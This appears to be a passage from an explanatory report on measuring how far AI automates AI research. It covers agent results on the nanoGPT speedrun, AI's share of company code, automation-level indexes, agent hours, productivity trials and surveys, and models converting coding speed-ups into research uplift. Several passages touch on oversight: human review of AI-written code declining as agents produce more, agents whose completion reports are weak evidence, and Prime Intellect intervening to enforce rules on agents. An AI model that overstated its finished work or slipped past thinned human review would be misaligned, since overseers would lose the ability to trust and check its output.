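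Newer models do much better, at least on the optimiser track, a narrower version of the contest. Entrants in this track can change only the optimiser and related settings, and compete to reach the target loss in the fewest training steps. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) covers two weeks of work by coding agents running Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. The agents made about 10,000 runs, using some 14,000 chip-hours. Opus 4.7 reached the target in 2,930 steps and GPT-5.5 in 2,950, against a human record of 2,990.

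That is an improvement of 2% or less on the human record, and people had devised much of the winning method. The agents could read other entrants' submissions, and both final versions relied on Contra-Muon, a recent variant of Muon that a human entrant had published. When Prime Intellect required every idea to pass a novelty check, neither agent improved on the baseline. The company, which builds tools for autonomous research, also intervened about 100 times, mostly to check on progress but sometimes to enforce the rules or restart an agent.

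Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes a stricter test the company ran later. Eighteen models made 153 attempts without internet access, starting from a baseline of 3,290 steps. The human record was 2,600 by then. Anthropic's Fable 5 reached 2,726 steps in 8.7 days, closing 82% of the gap to the human record, and Opus 5 closed 54%. GPT-5.5 reached only 3,234 steps, closing 8%. It had reached 2,950 when it could read human submissions, but it had two weeks then and about a day this time, so lack of access explains only part of the difference.

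Fable 5 beat every result that people or agents had achieved on this track by mid-May, without seeing the human entries. But Prime Intellect found no fundamentally new method in any of the runs, and every successful ingredient resembled something already in the literature. Cutting off internet access doesn't remove what a model learned in training, so the agents may have rediscovered these methods, recalled them, or both.

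## Measuring how much of the research work AI does

The speedrun list names the people or systems behind each record, but not how much of the work AI did. AI companies can find out more easily because they have their own code, internal messages and agent logs. The figures they publish from this data mostly measure AI's share of the work, and each company decides what to count.

### Who wrote the code

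The simplest measure is the percentage of new code that AI wrote. Google put its figure at over 25% in late 2024, then 50% and later 75%. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites the 50% figure as a sign of how widely developers have adopted AI tools. But Google also makes search, maps and office software, so its percentage covers a lot of code unrelated to AI research.

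According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged (accepted into its shared codebase) in May 2026. Before Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits.

Anthropic's leaders had publicly estimated 90% or more, but they included scripts and experimental code. The 80% figure covers only lines of production code that Anthropic can trace to Claude. The tracing misses some of Claude's lines, and other automatic tools wrote some of the rest, so people probably typed well under 20%.

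The narrower count is more reliable, but it leaves out much of the code that matters for algorithmic progress. If a researcher has an agent write scripts to test an optimiser at six model sizes, those scripts may never reach production, even if they lead to a discovery.

A newer figure comes from the prospectus Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports that Claude wrote more than 90% of contributions to the codebase in September 2026. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out that the prospectus doesn't define a contribution, which could be a line, an edit or a whole set of changes. Some of the apparent rise since May may therefore come from a change in what Anthropic counts.

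The prospectus also reports that the average volume of code per engineer is more than 45 times its 2024 level, which is hard to reconcile with Claude writing 90% of the code. People wrote nearly all the code in 2024. If Claude now wrote exactly 90%, the other 10% would still be 4.5 times as much code per engineer as in 2024, even though the company's engineers increasingly direct and review work instead of writing code themselves. Claude's share may be closer to 98%, which would leave about 0.9 times the 2024 amount. Alternatively, automatic tools may produce much of the remainder, or the two figures may count different things.

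Authorship shares also become less informative as they approach 100%. If people keep writing the same amount, AI has to write more than five times as much to raise its share from 90% to 98%.

The percentage also doesn't measure how valuable the code is. A line that changes how a model learns counts the same as one that labels a chart. Many of Anthropic's staff thought Claude's code was worse than their colleagues' in late 2025 and roughly as good by mid-2026, but a count of lines would have given both equal weight throughout.

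### How independently AI works

Epoch AI's list of research tasks comes with a scale that measures how independently AI works rather than how much of the work it does. Its automation levels (AL) run from AL0 to AL5. The table applies them to the earlier example of a team testing a new optimiser.

| Level | What AI does | In the optimiser example |
|---|---|---|
| AL0, not used | Adds nothing | People do all the work |
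| AL1, marginal | Helps occasionally with lookups, brainstorming or polishing | A researcher asks for a summary of an old paper |
| AL2, assists | Speeds up parts of the task while a person drives and reviews everything | AI fills in parts of a script the researcher is writing |
| AL3, collaborates | Does large pieces under close direction | AI writes whole scripts, and the researcher chooses the tests and puts the results together |
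| AL4, leads | Completes most of the task from a general request, while a person supervises and approves | The researcher asks whether the new optimiser beats the old one, then corrects and approves the agent's study |
| AL5, autonomous | Does the task from start to finish with little or no human involvement | An agent tests the optimiser and delivers a usable result unaided |

The levels are only a ranking, so AL4 doesn't mean twice as much automation as AL2. Epoch AI's researchers rated their own tasks and called the ratings "quite subjective". They hoped someone would turn the scale into a measure that could be tracked over time, and suggested that companies could sort their internal usage logs by task.

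Anthropic published an index of this kind on 17 September 2026. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes the method. The company sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents. It grouped them into 542 categories at several levels of detail, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude then investigated how each kind of task gets done and how much AI contributes, and a separate Claude model assigned the automation level.

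In August, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work (level AL4), up from under 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above and none was at AL5. So close to two-thirds of it was at AL3, where people still direct the work closely.

The conclusion that no work is at AL5 depends partly on how one reads the definition. Epoch AI's wording allows a little human involvement. In Anthropic's version, as Mint describes it, an AL5 system would identify a problem, decide what to do about it, and build, test and deploy a solution, all without people. An agent that restarts failed training runs unaided might meet Epoch AI's standard but not Anthropic's, because people chose the runs.

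The jump from under 1% to 26% may also exaggerate how much changed in six months. A task counts as AL4 once it crosses a threshold. If agents needed slightly too much direction on many tasks in February, a modest improvement could have moved all those tasks from AL3 to AL4 at about the same time.

Another problem is that the task list comes from July. By then agents had made some kinds of work much easier, so the list probably contains tasks that hardly anyone did in February. It will also miss tasks that people had stopped doing by July. Price indexes have a similar problem, because the result depends on which year's purchases economists use.

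Any percentage of "work" also needs a weight for each category, and the choice of weights can change the result a great deal. Imagine a laboratory with ten categories of work, in which AI leads three: monitoring runs, fixing failed jobs and cleaning data. With equal weights, AI leads 30% of the work. If those three categories contain 60% of all logged tasks, weighting by number of tasks gives 60%. If staff now spend only 10% of their time on them, weighting by staff hours gives 10%. A drawback of weighting by staff hours is that a task counts for less the more completely AI takes it over.

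Anthropic used Claude as both investigator and judge, which adds further uncertainty because the two models may make the same mistakes about what counts as finished work. Agents probably also wrote some of the records, and an agent's report that it completed a task is weak evidence that nobody had to fix the result.

An index built from written records will tend to undercount human judgement, even if the judge rates every recorded task correctly, because people often don't write their decisions down. For example, two researchers can abandon a bad project over lunch and leave no record of it, whereas writing a training script produces a file.

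Anthropic has said it will publish these measurements regularly. On 17 October, EconoTimes' *Claude Rated “Lead” for 26% of Anthropic R&D Work; None Fully Autonomous* (2026) still cited the September figures.

### How long agents run and what they cost

OpenAI's research organisation had 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday by mid-August 2026. An agent-workday is eight hours of an agent running, whatever it achieves. The ratio had been below 1 until June, so it more than tripled in that time. OpenAI counts everyone in the organisation as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure, and its data cover most agent use.

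An agent's running time is a poor measure of how much work it does, because it can write in a minute what would take a person an hour, spend a night repeating the same mistake, or sit idle. Two Anthropic economists and two outside researchers studied the company's own workforce. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that agent hours there passed human hours in March 2026. By August, the interactive agents that employees direct were working six times as many hours as the employees. But agents spent around 80% of their session time waiting for human input. If the sixfold figure includes that waiting, the agents did about 1.2 hours of active work for every human hour.

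A different count at the same company gives a much higher figure. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any one time in August. If that is an average over the whole day, the agents ran for 720,000 hours daily. Anthropic had 5,300 employees at the end of September, according to Infobae. If each worked eight hours a day, they would work 42,400 hours in total, or about one hour for every 17 agent-hours. The larger count includes agents that run without an employee directing each session, which may explain much of the difference.

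In mid-August, the median researcher at OpenAI, ranked by agent use, used more than $600 worth of AI output a day at customer prices, while the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000 worth. Heavy users therefore account for a large part of the total, so an average such as 3.1 agent-workdays is a poor guide to how a typical researcher works.

Business Standard reports that the value of Anthropic's internal Claude use first exceeded the monthly cost of its staff in April 2026. This comparison uses customer prices, which Anthropic sets and which may be well above its own costs. It also leaves out stock-based pay, which can be a large part of what an AI researcher earns. A company could raise AI's share of spending just by using a more expensive model for the same work.

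OpenAI has also sorted the tokens (short pieces of text) its coding agents produce by type of work, using Epoch AI's six research phases. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January 2026. By August every category had grown, notably technical help and monitoring runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal part of the total.

Some independent evidence suggests that the growth in technical help reflects real use. Several OpenAI teams that held office hours for researchers with broken experiments saw attendance fall during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts to a main internal support channel also declined, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that the posts moved to.

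The small share for planning is harder to interpret. It fits with OpenAI's statement that people still set the priorities, but planning needs far fewer words than programming. An agent might write 5,000 lines to test an optimiser and one sentence advising the team to drop it, and the sentence could matter more. The count also covers only coding agents, so it presumably leaves out researchers' discussions of ideas with ordinary chatbots. AI could therefore influence research direction more than planning's share of tokens suggests.

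### From share of work to share of credit

AI's share of the work can be much larger than its share of the credit, partly because people do more of whatever becomes cheap.

Suppose two laboratories report that AI writes 90% of their code. In the first, engineers used to write 10,000 lines a month, and agents now write 9,000 of those lines. In the second, engineers still write their 10,000 lines a month, and agents add 90,000 lines of dashboards, extra tests and tidying. Without agents, the first laboratory would have to find another way to produce most of its essential code, while the second would lose some conveniences.

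Anthropic gives a real example of such added work. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in the company's service a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but few companies would have assigned someone to them for that long. They also don't count as algorithmic progress, because they improved the service's reliability.

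The number of experiments can also be a misleading measure of AI's contribution. OpenAI's researchers each ran more experiments in August 2026 than in any month since tracking began in January 2025. They also had much more compute by then, so the increase isn't all due to agents. If researchers test their most promising ideas first, the additional experiments will on average be worth less than the earlier ones.

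As AI does more of the research work, the tasks it can't do remain just as important and take up more of people's time. A researcher who once spent 30 hours a week coding and 10 choosing experiments might now spend all 40 choosing experiments and checking agents' results. AI would then do most of the recorded tasks, but one person would still have to check every result. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the important bottlenecks, and over half of the successful agent tasks in its four-to-eight-hour range needed human intervention. At Anthropic, the share of interactive sessions spent on setting up, directing and supervising AI rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026.

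Anthropic argues that the part of the research that humans still do may matter less than it seems. Ideas like the Transformer come years apart, and most progress between them comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude is good at. If this is right, AI's share of the work may be a better guide to its share of the credit than the objections above suggest.

The evidence on past progress only partly supports the argument. Most of the gain in the MIT reconstruction came from the Transformer, which routine fixing would not obviously have produced. The later speedrun records and improvements in training data fit Anthropic's description much better, since both came largely from trying many small changes. AI's share of the work therefore seems a more reasonable guide to credit in periods without a major new idea, though those periods are hard to identify in advance.

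Companies also choose which measure to publish. Gear Live (2026) criticizes OpenAI's claim to have built an "automated research intern" because OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and graded the result. A similar criticism applies to Anthropic's code figures, because Anthropic uses them to promote a coding agent it sells. Companies can also have an incentive to report less automation, since reporting rapid automation may attract regulators. It isn't obvious which incentive is stronger, but a company can respond to either without inventing data, because defensible definitions can give very different percentages.

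### What an outside evaluator would need

According to Infobae, Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that no third party has verified several of its operating metrics. An evaluator could start with the code figures by taking a random sample of merged changes and checking who or what wrote them. Following the sample for a few months would show how much of the code people rewrote or deleted. The evaluator would also need the experimental scripts that never reach production, and would have to define a contribution the same way for every month in the series.

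To check Anthropic's index, researchers from outside the company could rate a sample of the 15,000 tasks without seeing Claude's ratings, and a rival developer's model could do the same. If the ratings agreed, Claude's role as judge would be much less of a concern. The evaluator should then recalculate the 26% with several sets of weights, and repeat the exercise with a task list from February. For agent hours, the logs would have to separate active work from waiting, and output that people used from output they threw away.

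Chan and colleagues propose fourteen measures and recommend using them together, because none tracks automation perfectly. They include how researchers spend their time, how a company divides its compute, how many researchers it employs, and what share of research spending goes to capital rather than labour. Another is how much staff use AI for high-stakes decisions, which reflects judgement better than counting lines of code or tokens. Time-tracking software could help measure how researchers spend their time, and outsiders can already estimate headcount and compute from public sources.

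Evaluators' access to internal systems and data matters as much as the choice of measures. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and recommended larger staff surveys with more finely graded answers. METR would probably have rejected the report's conclusion that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low if it had seen only the company's original evidence, but it accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model. Anthropic has since said that it will bring in evaluators from several organisations. According to Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, their access to internal systems and data would be comparable to that of employees.

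With that access, an evaluator could examine the improvements themselves as well as AI's share of the work. For each change adopted in a large training run, the records might show who proposed it, who designed the test, who decided to trust the result, and how much compute the change saved. This would resemble the speedrun list, but would also record AI's part in each step. Companies have good commercial reasons to keep such a list secret. For some of the measures they propose, Chan and colleagues suggest that governments set up confidential reporting and perhaps publish only industry-wide totals, which could work here too.

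## Measuring how much faster researchers work with AI

Measuring how much AI speeds up researchers requires an estimate of how long the same work would take without it, which AI's share of the work doesn't show. Three ways to get one are to randomly assign who may use AI, to ask company staff to imagine working without it, and to compare people's output before and after they started using it. Most of the evidence concerns programming rather than research as a whole. The estimates range from a slowdown to gains of more than tenfold.

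### Randomised trials

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. Sixteen programmers listed real tasks from open-source projects they had worked on for five years on average. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and a simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use it. Because they defined each task before the flip, they couldn't inflate AI's measured effect by splitting one job into several or by writing longer code.

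Across 246 tasks, the programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, a coding speed-up of 0.84 (1 ÷ 1.19). They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted cuts of nearly 40%.

The slowdown finding is now out of date. Most participants used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which are far weaker than the agents of 2026, and over half had never used Cursor, the AI code editor that METR gave them. They also knew their projects very well, which left less for AI to add. Their misjudgement of how AI affected their speed may stay relevant for longer, since surveys rely on the same kind of judgement.

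METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial. The returning programmers took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new recruits took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain why they consider these results unreliable.

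The main problem was that many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part because they would have had to do about half of their tasks without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably reduced participation too. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One participant completed none of the tasks they were assigned to do without AI.

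Another participant avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Suppose this person has one such task and nine ordinary ones, each taking 1.8 hours with AI and 2 without. All ten would take 18.2 hours with AI and 38 without, so AI would cut the total time by 52%. If the participant withholds the long task, the trial can detect only the 10% cut on the other nine.

The 52% could be misleading too. Without AI, the participant might never have attempted the long task, in which case AI didn't save 18 hours. METR (2026) thinks its estimates are probably too low, but calls them only very weak evidence of how much speeds have risen since early 2025. Agents also made it harder to record time, because participants often worked on something else while an agent ran.

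### Asking the people who do the work

A survey can include people who would never join a trial. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams, and the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with the company's Mythos Preview model as they would have without any AI. The question covered only the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude some of the extra work that AI makes easy. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower, partly because METR had found that programmers overestimate how much AI helps them.

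METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median answers to three questions about the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. One of these questions asked how many months the respondent would need without AI to match last month's work. Another asked how many copies of the respondent, all working without AI, the team would have to hire to replace them.

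METR gives an example of how AI can speed up work without adding much value. An academic spends 4 hours of a 40-hour week using AI to make a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. The week's work would have taken 36 + 120 = 156 hours without AI, an apparent speed-up of 3.9, but the website may add very little to the research.

The value figures may still be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those who did may have had unusually strong views on AI. METR also examined seven respondents who reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more value questions. It could check the public output of two, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. They may have been more realistic because they knew about the earlier trial, or they may have put too much weight on it.

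The median respondent also estimated a gain of 1.3 times for March 2025, when AI was slowing down the participants in METR's first trial. This is another reason to discount the respondents' answers, though the two groups did different work and the respondents may have been right.

A company's own survey can have more basic faults. METR reviewed the staff survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and objected to its framing, small sample and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". According to METR, the surveys in Anthropic's system cards for Opus 4.5 and 4.6 each had fewer than 20 respondents, so a single answer would change the result by more than five percentage points. METR also thought the risk report overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

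By October 2026 the self-reported gains were much larger. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* covers an 11-week METR investigation that drew on informal Slack polls and interviews. Employees using Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. Meanwhile, benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before.

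These figures don't necessarily conflict. The 12 describes individual productivity with the newest model, while the 1.9 describes the models' progress over a year in which the agents were still improving. A company's staff can report a twelvefold gain without the company making progress twelve times as fast. Outsiders can't examine the comparison closely because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

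OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of their team's compute and, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. If a team with agents and 60% of its people can do as much as the full team without agents, the agents multiply output per person by 1 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.7.

This implied gain is far below the multiples that Anthropic's staff reported, though the comparison is rough. Researchers may want to keep colleagues for reasons unrelated to output. The calculation also assumes that output rises in proportion to headcount. If the last few people added to a team contribute less than the first, giving up 40% of the team reduces output by less than 40%, and the implied gain is below 1.7. Still, researchers can probably picture a smaller team more easily than working without AI.

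### Counting what people produce

Companies can count output instead of relying on anyone's judgement. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic doesn't reward staff for writing more lines, but it calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. It later reported a figure of more than 45 times in its prospectus. If both figures measure the same thing, the amount of code merged per engineer grew more than fivefold in a few months.

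AI may use more lines to do the same job, in which case line counts overstate the speedup. Kwa compared the code from METR's first trial and found that programmers added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. The range is wide because only ten programmers had suitable data. Dividing by his rough central estimate of 1.83 would reduce Anthropic's eightfold increase to 4.4-fold.

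People also use AI to write code they wouldn't have bothered to write by hand. Kwa's examples from METR include a diagram of how a project's tasks depend on each other and a complete reworking of a project's statistics to check one result. He suggests such code might be worth only 5–20% as much as ordinary code.

The two distortions compound. In an invented example, an engineer who used to write 100 lines of code a day now merges 800, but 500 of them are worth a tenth as much as the old ones. The day's code is then worth 300 + 50 = 350 of the old lines. If AI also uses 1.83 lines where a person would use one, the figure falls to 191, so the engineer merges eight times as much code but produces only 1.9 times as much useful code. Kwa expects the distortions to be smaller and estimates that researcher uplift from coding agents at Anthropic is around 2.5.

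The average also depends on who is counted, and Anthropic counts everyone who has contributed code in the past twelve months. If salespeople start making occasional changes with AI, they will probably lower the average and make it understate the gain among engineers.

Epoch AI asked three leading AI models to estimate how long an experienced engineer without AI would need to reproduce each change merged into OpenAI's public Codex repository. Unlike counting lines, this method largely corrects for wordy code, but it doesn't correct for work of little value. By these estimates, a single contributor produced more than 24 hours' worth of work on a small but growing share of days. METR (2026) used a similar approach on the coding sessions of seven of its technical staff and estimated time savings of 1.5 to 13 times. The researcher who did the analysis believes the true gain in productivity was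 substantially lower.

The number of experiments researchers run is as hard to interpret as the amount of code they write, though experiments might seem closer to research. The record number of experiments per researcher at OpenAI in August 2026 could partly reflect the company's extra compute, since researchers with more chips would probably run more experiments even without agents.

### Comparing people with and without AI

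*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tried to separate AI's effect from the effects of other changes at a software company, which a simple before-and-after count would mix together. The study covered 802 developers. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer had set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a set of code changes that a developer submits for review before they are added to the shared code.

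Pull requests per active developer rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. He et al. then compared each developer's output before and after they began using AI, and subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. This left a 1.46-fold increase, their main estimate. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept rising as they used it more.

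Even this estimate depends heavily on the method. Two alternative methods, which compared each AI user only with developers who hadn't yet started using it, gave average gains of 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate the effect. Output rose across the company in early 2026, when AI use was also rising steeply, and the methods attribute that shared rise to the date rather than to AI.

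Deliberate gaming of the pull request count is unlikely, although a public target gives people a reason to do it, for example by splitting their work into smaller pull requests. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, though this could also happen if AI wrote wordier code. Features and bug fixes increased more than routine maintenance, and extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain. The researchers accept that their evidence doesn't show how much the added code was worth.

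The gain was about 44% in code repositories created since 2022 but only 12% in older ones, where it was not statistically significant. This might help explain METR's early result, since participants in the first trial worked on large, mature projects. Researchers often write new code for each experiment, so the larger figure may be more relevant to them. But the company gave its developers unlimited AI budgets and encouraged them to experiment, and He and colleagues regard their results as an upper bound for the industry.

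Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured the gains at later stages of software production. They studied over 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, before AI use was so widespread. The table gives their estimates of the combined effect of AI autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work independently.

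| Measure of output | Level after adopting AI, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3× |
| Files changed | 3.9× |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8× |
| Pull requests | 2.5× |
| Projects worked on | 1.5× |
| Releases (packaged versions for users) | 1.3× |

The same developers could therefore report a gain of 17 times or 1.3 times, depending on what they counted. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces. The number of new apps had generally risen, but total use of new apps in their first three months hadn't risen in any of the four.

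They attribute the pattern to bottlenecks, because people still have to combine, check and release what AI writes. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, so one is a poor replacement for the other. In a simple model with that elasticity, where code and human effort start out equally important and human effort stays fixed, even an unlimited supply of code would raise final output by only 26%. This isn't their forecast, since their full model has several stages, but it shows how a very large gain in one task can add little to final output.

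Releases may understate the benefit, since some projects publish new versions on a fixed schedule regardless of how much their developers have finished. AI researchers also don't usually work towards a software release. Their closest equivalent would be an improvement that the company adopts in a large training run. Even so, these estimates make it risky to treat a rise in code or experiments as an equal rise in research.

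### When people can't keep up with reviewing

AI can write code faster than people can check it. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and an AI system reviewed 84%, up from about 19%.

The remaining human reviews also became less thorough. People commented on 39% of pull requests at the start and 21% at the end, while the share they approved without comment stayed at around half. These changes don't lower the number of merged pull requests, and a company can raise that number by reviewing less carefully.

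Code quality didn't obviously suffer. The share of pull requests that undid earlier work fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with bug fixes than with new features. But these tests are coarse and would miss code that works but is hard to change later.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public code repositories from 224 organisations that develop AI. People formally reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, and the rate for AI-assisted ones was typically about 8 percentage points lower. The gap disappears after weighting by contributor, so it may depend more on who submits the code than on whether AI helped. The review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30% among "fleet operators", the study's term for contributors who appear to run many agents at once.

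Anthropic has also found that human review is a new bottleneck, and its AI reviewer now reads every proposed change. In a retrospective test, the company estimated that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its claude.ai service. In research, a similar missed error could be a false result that sends other researchers in the wrong direction for weeks. An accurate measure of researcher uplift would have to subtract that lost time.

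### A better experiment inside an AI company

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that compared two AI models, so no one had to work without AI. METR randomly assigned participants to Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 and gave each person eight hours of active working time to make the same fine-tuning script run faster. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

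Because everyone had the same task, participants couldn't hold back the work that AI helped with most, and writing longer code didn't improve their results. But the 1.8 is one model's advantage over another, so it doesn't show how much either helps compared with no AI. The task, optimising a script, also has an unusually clear measure of success and mainly tests engineering.

An AI company could extend this design to research. It might give several small teams the same goal, such as reducing the compute a model needs to reach a given loss, and let them choose their own methods. It would randomly assign each team the current model, a model from a year earlier, or no AI. Every team would get the same number of chips, because a team with more chips could run more experiments regardless of its AI tools. The company would record the cost of running the agents separately.

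Judges who didn't know which tools a team had used would then test its best improvement on a larger model. A team would therefore get no credit for needlessly long code, unnecessary experiments or a gain that disappears in larger models. Time spent checking and correcting the agents' work would count towards the total.

Assigning whole teams has drawbacks. METR points out that randomising people instead of tasks makes small effects harder to detect and can put off even more participants. An employer can reduce the reluctance to take part by making the experiment part of the job. Small effects would still be hard to detect, but if AI makes researchers several times as productive, a modest number of teams might be enough to show it.

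Withholding AI from some researchers would slow research, though perhaps not by much. If AI doubles a researcher's output, taking it away from 40 people in a research staff of 1,000 for a month would lose the equivalent of 20 people's work, or 2% of that month's research. Staff who rely on agents might also need to practice working without them before the experiment begins. Otherwise the experiment would partly measure the shock of losing a familiar tool.

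The company should also ask participants and their managers to estimate AI's effect before they see the results. METR recommends surveying managers because they may give less biased answers than the people doing the work. If participants said AI made them four times as productive and the experiment found they were twice as productive, the company would know roughly how much to discount the estimates in its next staff survey, at least until the models changed.

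## Converting faster coding into faster algorithmic progress

Economists have simple formulas for converting a coding speed-up into researcher uplift, and researcher uplift into faster algorithmic progress, but nobody has good measurements of the inputs.

### From Amdahl's law to a production function

Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the overall gain from speeding up one part of a job. If coding takes up a share β of a researcher's time and becomes g times as fast, then

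researcher uplift = 1 ÷ [(1 − β) + β/g]

This rule explains why the researcher in the earlier example, who spends half the week coding, can at most double their output even if coding takes no time.

The law assumes fixed proportions of code and other work, but when code is cheap, a researcher can test six versions of an idea instead of spending a day deciding which one to test. A production function, which gives the output from any mix of inputs, allows for this. The simplest common one is Cobb-Douglas:

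Y = C^β × O^(1−β)

Y is research output, C is the amount of code, O is the amount of everything else, and β is the share of time that went on coding before AI. The constant-elasticity formula is more general:

Y = [β × C^ρ + (1−β) × O^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily code can replace other work. At σ = 0, code can't replace any other work, and at σ = 1 the formula becomes Cobb-Douglas. Above 1, a large supply of code can make up for most of a shortage of other work.

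If researchers divide their time as productively as possible, a coding speed-up of g produces an uplift U of

U = [β × g^(σ−1) + (1−β)]^(1/(σ−1))

Setting σ to 0 gives Amdahl's law again. If coding initially takes half the time and becomes four times faster, the uplift is 1.6 at σ = 0, about 1.8 at σ = 0.5, 2 at σ = 1 and 2.5 at σ = 2. Instant coding would at most double output at σ = 0 and quadruple it at σ = 0.5, but there is no limit when σ is 1 or more.

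Part of the gain from faster coding comes from programmers moving the time they save into other work. With the elasticity of 0.25 that Demirer and colleagues estimated for software, output could rise by at most 26% if human effort stayed fixed, but about 2.5-fold if programmers could move all the hours they saved.

### What eight times the code implies

Coding speed is hard to observe, so in July 2026 Kwa inferred it from the eightfold rise in the code that Anthropic's contributors merge. Under Cobb-Douglas, researchers spend the same share of their time on coding however fast it gets, so merging eight times as much code implies coding eight times as fast. With β at one half, researcher uplift is 8^0.5, or 2.83.

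Using a different elasticity hardly changes the result, as Kwa's calculations show.

| Elasticity σ | Implied coding speed-up | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114× | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23× | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8× | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8× | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2× | 95% | 3.07 |

If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers will spend less of their time coding once it gets faster. They could then produce eight times the code only if coding had become far faster, which would free a lot of time for other work. If code is a good substitute, they will spend nearly all their time on it, and a much smaller speed-up explains the extra code. These effects almost cancel, so the implied gain in algorithmic progress is similar in both cases.

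They cancel this well only because the figure is 8, which is close to e², or about 7.4. When code output has grown by a factor of e², small changes in σ around 1 have no effect on uplift. Putting Anthropic's later figure of 45 into the same formulas gives an uplift of about 3.7 at σ = 0.5 and about 12 at σ = 2, so the elasticity then matters a great deal.

Kwa also uses the table to argue that σ is at least 0.5, because he doubts that coding is more than 23 times as fast or that contributors spend less than 17% of their time on it. His argument depends on whether directing an agent counts as coding, and it assumes that people only write code that is worth their time.

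The share of time spent on coding matters much more than σ. With eight times the code, raising the share from 30% to 70% raises the uplift from 1.9 to 4.3 under Cobb-Douglas. Kwa chose a share of one half because it was roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable, and he says a fuller analysis should vary it.

The simple calculation treats all code alike, although AI probably helps least with the code that matters most. Kwa therefore split coding into low-stakes and high-stakes work and assumed that AI's speed-up on high-stakes work was the cube root of its speed-up on low-stakes work. If coding time was split evenly between the two before AI, an eightfold increase in code implies that AI made low-stakes code 23 times as fast to write and high-stakes code 2.8 times as fast, for an uplift of 2.49. The uplift ranges from 2.33 to 2.66 across the splits he finds plausible.

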